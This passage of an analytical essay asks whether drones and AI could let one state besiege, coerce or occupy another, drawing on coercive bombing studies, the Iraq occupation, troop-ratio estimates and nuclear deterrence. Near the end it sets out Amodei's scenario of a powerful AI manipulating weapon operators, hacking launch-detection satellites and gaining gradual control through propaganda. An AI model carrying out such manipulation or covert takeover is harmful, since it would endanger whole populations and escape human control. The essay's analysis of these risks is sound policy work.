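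Turchin put the chance of drones causing human extinction at about 1%. He thought they were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilization in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. An FPV drone costs about $500, fifty times his upper limit on price, so that condition is still far from being met. But besieging one city would require much less than causing a global catastrophe, and Choussat's scenario could happen even if most of Turchin's conditions failed.

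The best objection to Choussat concerns supply. A siege has to last, and drones break, run out of power or get destroyed. Suppose that an attacker needs N working drones in a city to keep people indoors, that he loses a share w of them each day, and that defences stop a share s of the replacements. He has to send

wN/(1 − s)

drones every day. If he needs 10,000 drones, loses 10% a day and faces Ukraine's 83% interception rate, he has to send about 5,900 a day. That is more than twenty times as many as Russia was launching at the whole of Ukraine in late November. Only the interception rate is real, but the example shows that defenders would not have to stop every drone. They could also use decoys to make the drones waste themselves, or attack the factories and launch sites.

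Besieging a city with drones gets harder the farther it is from the front. For a nearby city such as Kherson, the attacker could use the short-range drones that Russia already makes by the thousand each day. To reach a distant city, he would need larger aircraft, which cost more and are easier to track. He could also cut off food and water, as besieging armies have long done, or bomb a power station, which may do more damage for the money than attacking people one at a time.

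A besieged city is also of little use to a ruler who wants to govern it. People trapped at home can't work, pay taxes or carry out his orders. A siege helps him only if someone gives in to the threat of it or of another one.

### Bombing people to make them obey

Governments have made this kind of threat from the air for more than a century. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined 33 bombing campaigns between 1917 and 1991. He distinguished between punishment, which hurts civilians to make them or their leaders give in, and denial, which aims to convince leaders that their army cannot achieve its goals. Punishment hardly ever worked when the issue was important to the country under attack, but denial sometimes did. Bombed civilians were usually too busy surviving, or too angry with the attacker, to rebel against their own government.

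In Vietnam, bombing worked better against a conventional invasion than against guerrilla war. From 1965 to 1968, the United States bombed the North to make it stop supporting guerrillas in the South. This failed, partly because the guerrillas needed few supplies. In 1972 the North invaded the South with tanks and regular troops, which needed a lot of fuel and ammunition. Bombing helped stop the invasion, and the North signed a peace agreement in January 1973. But it conquered the South two years later, so even successful coercion did not last long.

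Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested Pape's theory statistically on a larger set of cases. Like Pape, they found that bombing was more likely to succeed when the target country's military was vulnerable, while the vulnerability of its civilians made no clear difference.

Critics dispute how Pape explains individual cases. He attributes Japan's surrender in 1945 mainly to the naval blockade and the Soviet attack, which left its army with no workable plan, but many historians think the atomic bombs were decisive. In 1999 Yugoslavia withdrew from Kosovo after 78 days of NATO bombing, without a ground invasion. Stephen Hosmer, in a study for the research organization RAND, concluded that President Slobodan Milošević gave in mainly because he expected much heavier bombing. But Milošević had also lost Russia's support and had reason to fear an invasion. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argue that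 it makes little sense to ask whether air power can win alone, because attackers nearly always combine it with other kinds of pressure.

In the critics' best examples, a government survived to carry out the surrender. Milošević ordered his own troops to leave Kosovo. Japan's emperor told his people to stop fighting, and the Americans then ruled through Japanese ministries with only about five soldiers per 1,000 people. A winner that can kill a country's officials can therefore govern through them if they agree to serve it. A country with enough drones might be able to force a surrender like this without invading. It could then enforce its decrees through the defeated state's own police. But if the government has collapsed or nobody obeys it, threatening its officials won't make everyone else comply.

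### The first two orders in Iraq

After the fall of Saddam Hussein, the Coalition Provisional Authority ruled Iraq under an American diplomat, Paul Bremer. He governed by decree, signing orders that had the force of law though no Iraqi had voted on them.

Bremer's first order, of 16 May 2003, purged the Iraqi state of members of the Baath party, through which Saddam had ruled. It removed members of the party's four highest ranks from government jobs, along with any full member in the top three levels of management of a ministry, university, hospital or other state body. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 20,000 to 100,000. They included teachers, engineers and administrators who knew how to keep public services running, and many had joined the party to get promoted. The CIA's chief officer in Baghdad warned Bremer that the order would drive tens of thousands of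 Baathists underground.

A week later, the second order dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. About 385,000 soldiers lost their jobs. They still had military training, and many had weapons at home. In June, American troops shot two people dead at a protest by former soldiers in Baghdad. A few days later, the authority announced monthly payments to most of the soldiers, but many already had good reason to hate it.

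Bremer later argued that there was no army left to dissolve, because the soldiers had gone home and looters had stripped the barracks. He also thought recalling the army would have alienated the Shia majority and the Kurds, whom it had helped Saddam repress. Other Americans in Baghdad had been talking to Iraqi officers who were willing to bring their men back, and one group had collected more than 100,000 names. Some units would probably have been useless or disloyal, but the occupiers could have paid the soldiers and chosen among them.

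Both orders were easy to enforce, because an employer can dismiss people just by refusing to pay them or let them in. The old army never returned. But the aim was a safe and stable Iraq with a new government. Instead, an insurgency grew through the summer of 2003 and turned into a civil war in 2006. More than 100,000 civilians and nearly 4,500 American soldiers had died by the time the Americans left in 2011. Former officers gave the insurgents military skill, and some later held senior positions in Islamic State, the jihadist group that captured the city of Mosul in 2014.

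The orders were one of several causes. Looting had begun in April 2003, before Bremer arrived, and foreign jihadists would have attacked the occupiers anyway. Iraqi politicians also extended the purge after taking charge of it. Still, the Americans had dismissed the people they might have ruled through and given many of them a reason to fight.

### Twenty troops per thousand people

James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, studied how many soldiers and police it takes to keep order in a population. In a peaceful country, a few per 1,000 residents are enough. Britain used about 20 per 1,000 against insurgents in Malaya and later in Northern Ireland, and NATO sent roughly that proportion to Bosnia and Kosovo. For the 25 million people in Iraq, the same ratio would have required

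25,000,000 × 20/1,000 = 500,000 troops.

The United States and its allies had about 170,000 troops in Iraq in mid-2003, or 6.8 per 1,000 inhabitants. That left them 330,000 short, and Bremer had just dismissed more Iraqi soldiers than that. Before the war, the head of the US Army, General Eric Shinseki, had told Congress that an occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called the estimate "wildly off the mark".

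A force of 500,000 would have been very hard to maintain because soldiers need time at home to rest and train. If a third of the army were abroad at any time, keeping 500,000 soldiers in Iraq would have required an army of 1.5 million, slightly more than the entire active American military at the time.

The ratio is only a rule of thumb that Quinlivan drew from a small number of cases. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman later examined 171 campaigns against insurgents and found that larger forces did somewhat better, but with no distinct improvement at 20 per 1,000. The evidence from Iraq is hard to interpret. Violence fell steeply after 2007, when the United States sent about 30,000 more troops. By then Iraq also had more than 400,000 soldiers and police on paper, so the total had passed 20 per 1,000.

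But Sunni tribal leaders had also turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, the most violent insurgent group, and the Americans paid about 100,000 men, many of them former insurgents, around $300 a month to guard their own neighbourhoods. A year of these payments would cost about $360 million, roughly what the United States was spending on the war each day. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro concluded in 2012 that the extra troops and the tribal alliances had both been necessary, because the troops could protect men from reprisals for changing sides.

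### Which of the troops' tasks machines could do

The troops in Iraq spent much of their time watching roads, guarding buildings, carrying supplies and looking for bombs. They also searched houses, held prisoners, trained police officers and negotiated with local leaders. Some of these tasks would be much easier to automate than others:

| Task | What machines could do | What would still need people |
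|---|---|---|
| Watching roads, borders and pipelines | Most of the watching | Dealing with whoever the machines found |
| Moving supplies and clearing bombs | Much of the driving and the riskiest searches | Loading, repairs and difficult cases |
| Guarding buildings and checkpoints | Checking identities and stopping vehicles | Searching people and settling disputes |
| Raids and prisons | Finding an address and scouting the rooms | Arresting, moving and looking after prisoners |
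| Working with Iraqis | Translating and keeping records | Making promises that people believed |

Machines already do some of the dangerous transport in Ukraine. Zelensky says ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions at the front in the first three months of 2026. AI translation might have made an even bigger difference in Iraq, where few American soldiers spoke Arabic and many depended on interpreters whom insurgents tried to kill.

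Machines would have had to do about two-thirds of the work of 500,000 people to make up the whole shortfall. Surveillance, transport and routine guarding might account for a large part of that, but nobody has measured how the troops divided their time. Automation would create new work, as the software's alerts did for the police in Xinjiang. But armed machines would not have fled the way thousands of Iraqi soldiers did at Mosul.

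Finding insurgents depended on information from their neighbours, who gave it when they thought the Americans or their allies would protect them from revenge. A drone overhead might discourage an attack in the street, but it could do little to protect an informant from cousins who knew he had talked. The Americans also collected fingerprints, photographs and iris scans from about three million Iraqis. They could use these to identify a man they had met before, but not to find out whose side he was on.

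An occupier willing to treat every resident as an enemy would need less information. He could close roads and kill anyone who went out, as in Choussat's siege. But he would need Iraqis to cooperate if he wanted to pump oil or get children into school, and cooperation was scarce even when the Americans were offering wages.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter a conqueror?

Nobody has yet tried to conquer a country with nuclear weapons. Amodei, who worries that one country could use AI to subdue others, is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect a country against a far superior AI. He compares a war between such unequal sides to one between humans and mice.

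He suggests several ways nuclear deterrence might fail. A powerful AI might find a way to detect and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect a launch. The attacker could also take control gradually through surveillance and propaganda, so that there was never an obvious moment to retaliate. Or the attacker could send a drone swarm and bet that the victim would not start a nuclear war over it.

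One reply is that a strike against a nuclear arsenal would have to be almost perfect. Suppose that conquest is worth G to the attacker, that retaliation would cost him L, and that the chance of retaliation is q. Attacking is worthwhile only if

(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G/(G + L).

If losing several cities would be 99 times as bad for the attacker as conquest would be good, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1%. If the victim has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent probability d of destroying each one, he needs d¹⁰ > 0.99, so d must be about 99.9%. He would also have to deal with any missiles on land, and he could not rehearse the attack.

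The outcomes might not be independent, though, because a new way of finding submarines could expose all ten at once. Britain and France usually have only one missile submarine each on patrol, so destroying it could remove most of either country's ability to retaliate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017, before today's AI, that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

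Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more confident that deterrence will survive. In a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, they argue that submarines and mobile missiles would still be physically hard to find even with AI, and that the defender can respond with countermeasures. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help a country deceive its enemy's sensors as well as improve its own. These arguments are strongest when both sides have similar AI. Amodei is concerned about one side being far ahead, in which case the defender's decoys might be much less convincing.

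The war in Ukraine somewhat supports his point about bluffing. Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country. Yet in June 2025 Ukraine attacked its air bases with smuggled drones, and said it had hit 41 aircraft. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) calculates from official reports that Russian air defences shot down an average of 371 Ukrainian drones a day in 2026, and 1,441 in one night in November. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in response. But these attacks did not threaten Russia with conquest, and a government facing conquest might take greater risks.

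Leaders would find it harder to counter gradual control through surveillance and propaganda with a threat, because they may not notice it or may disagree about what is happening. Gradual control would also be harder to achieve. The attacker would have to get into the country's communications and persuade its people without their government finding out. They would have to keep this up for years, because the effect of a single chatbot conversation fades.

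Amodei wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their arsenals more secure, but he warns that nobody knows which defences would work against a powerful AI. Only nine countries have their own nuclear weapons. The rest would have to rely on conventional forces or on an ally's promise to risk its own cities to defend them. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no ally that has made such a promise.
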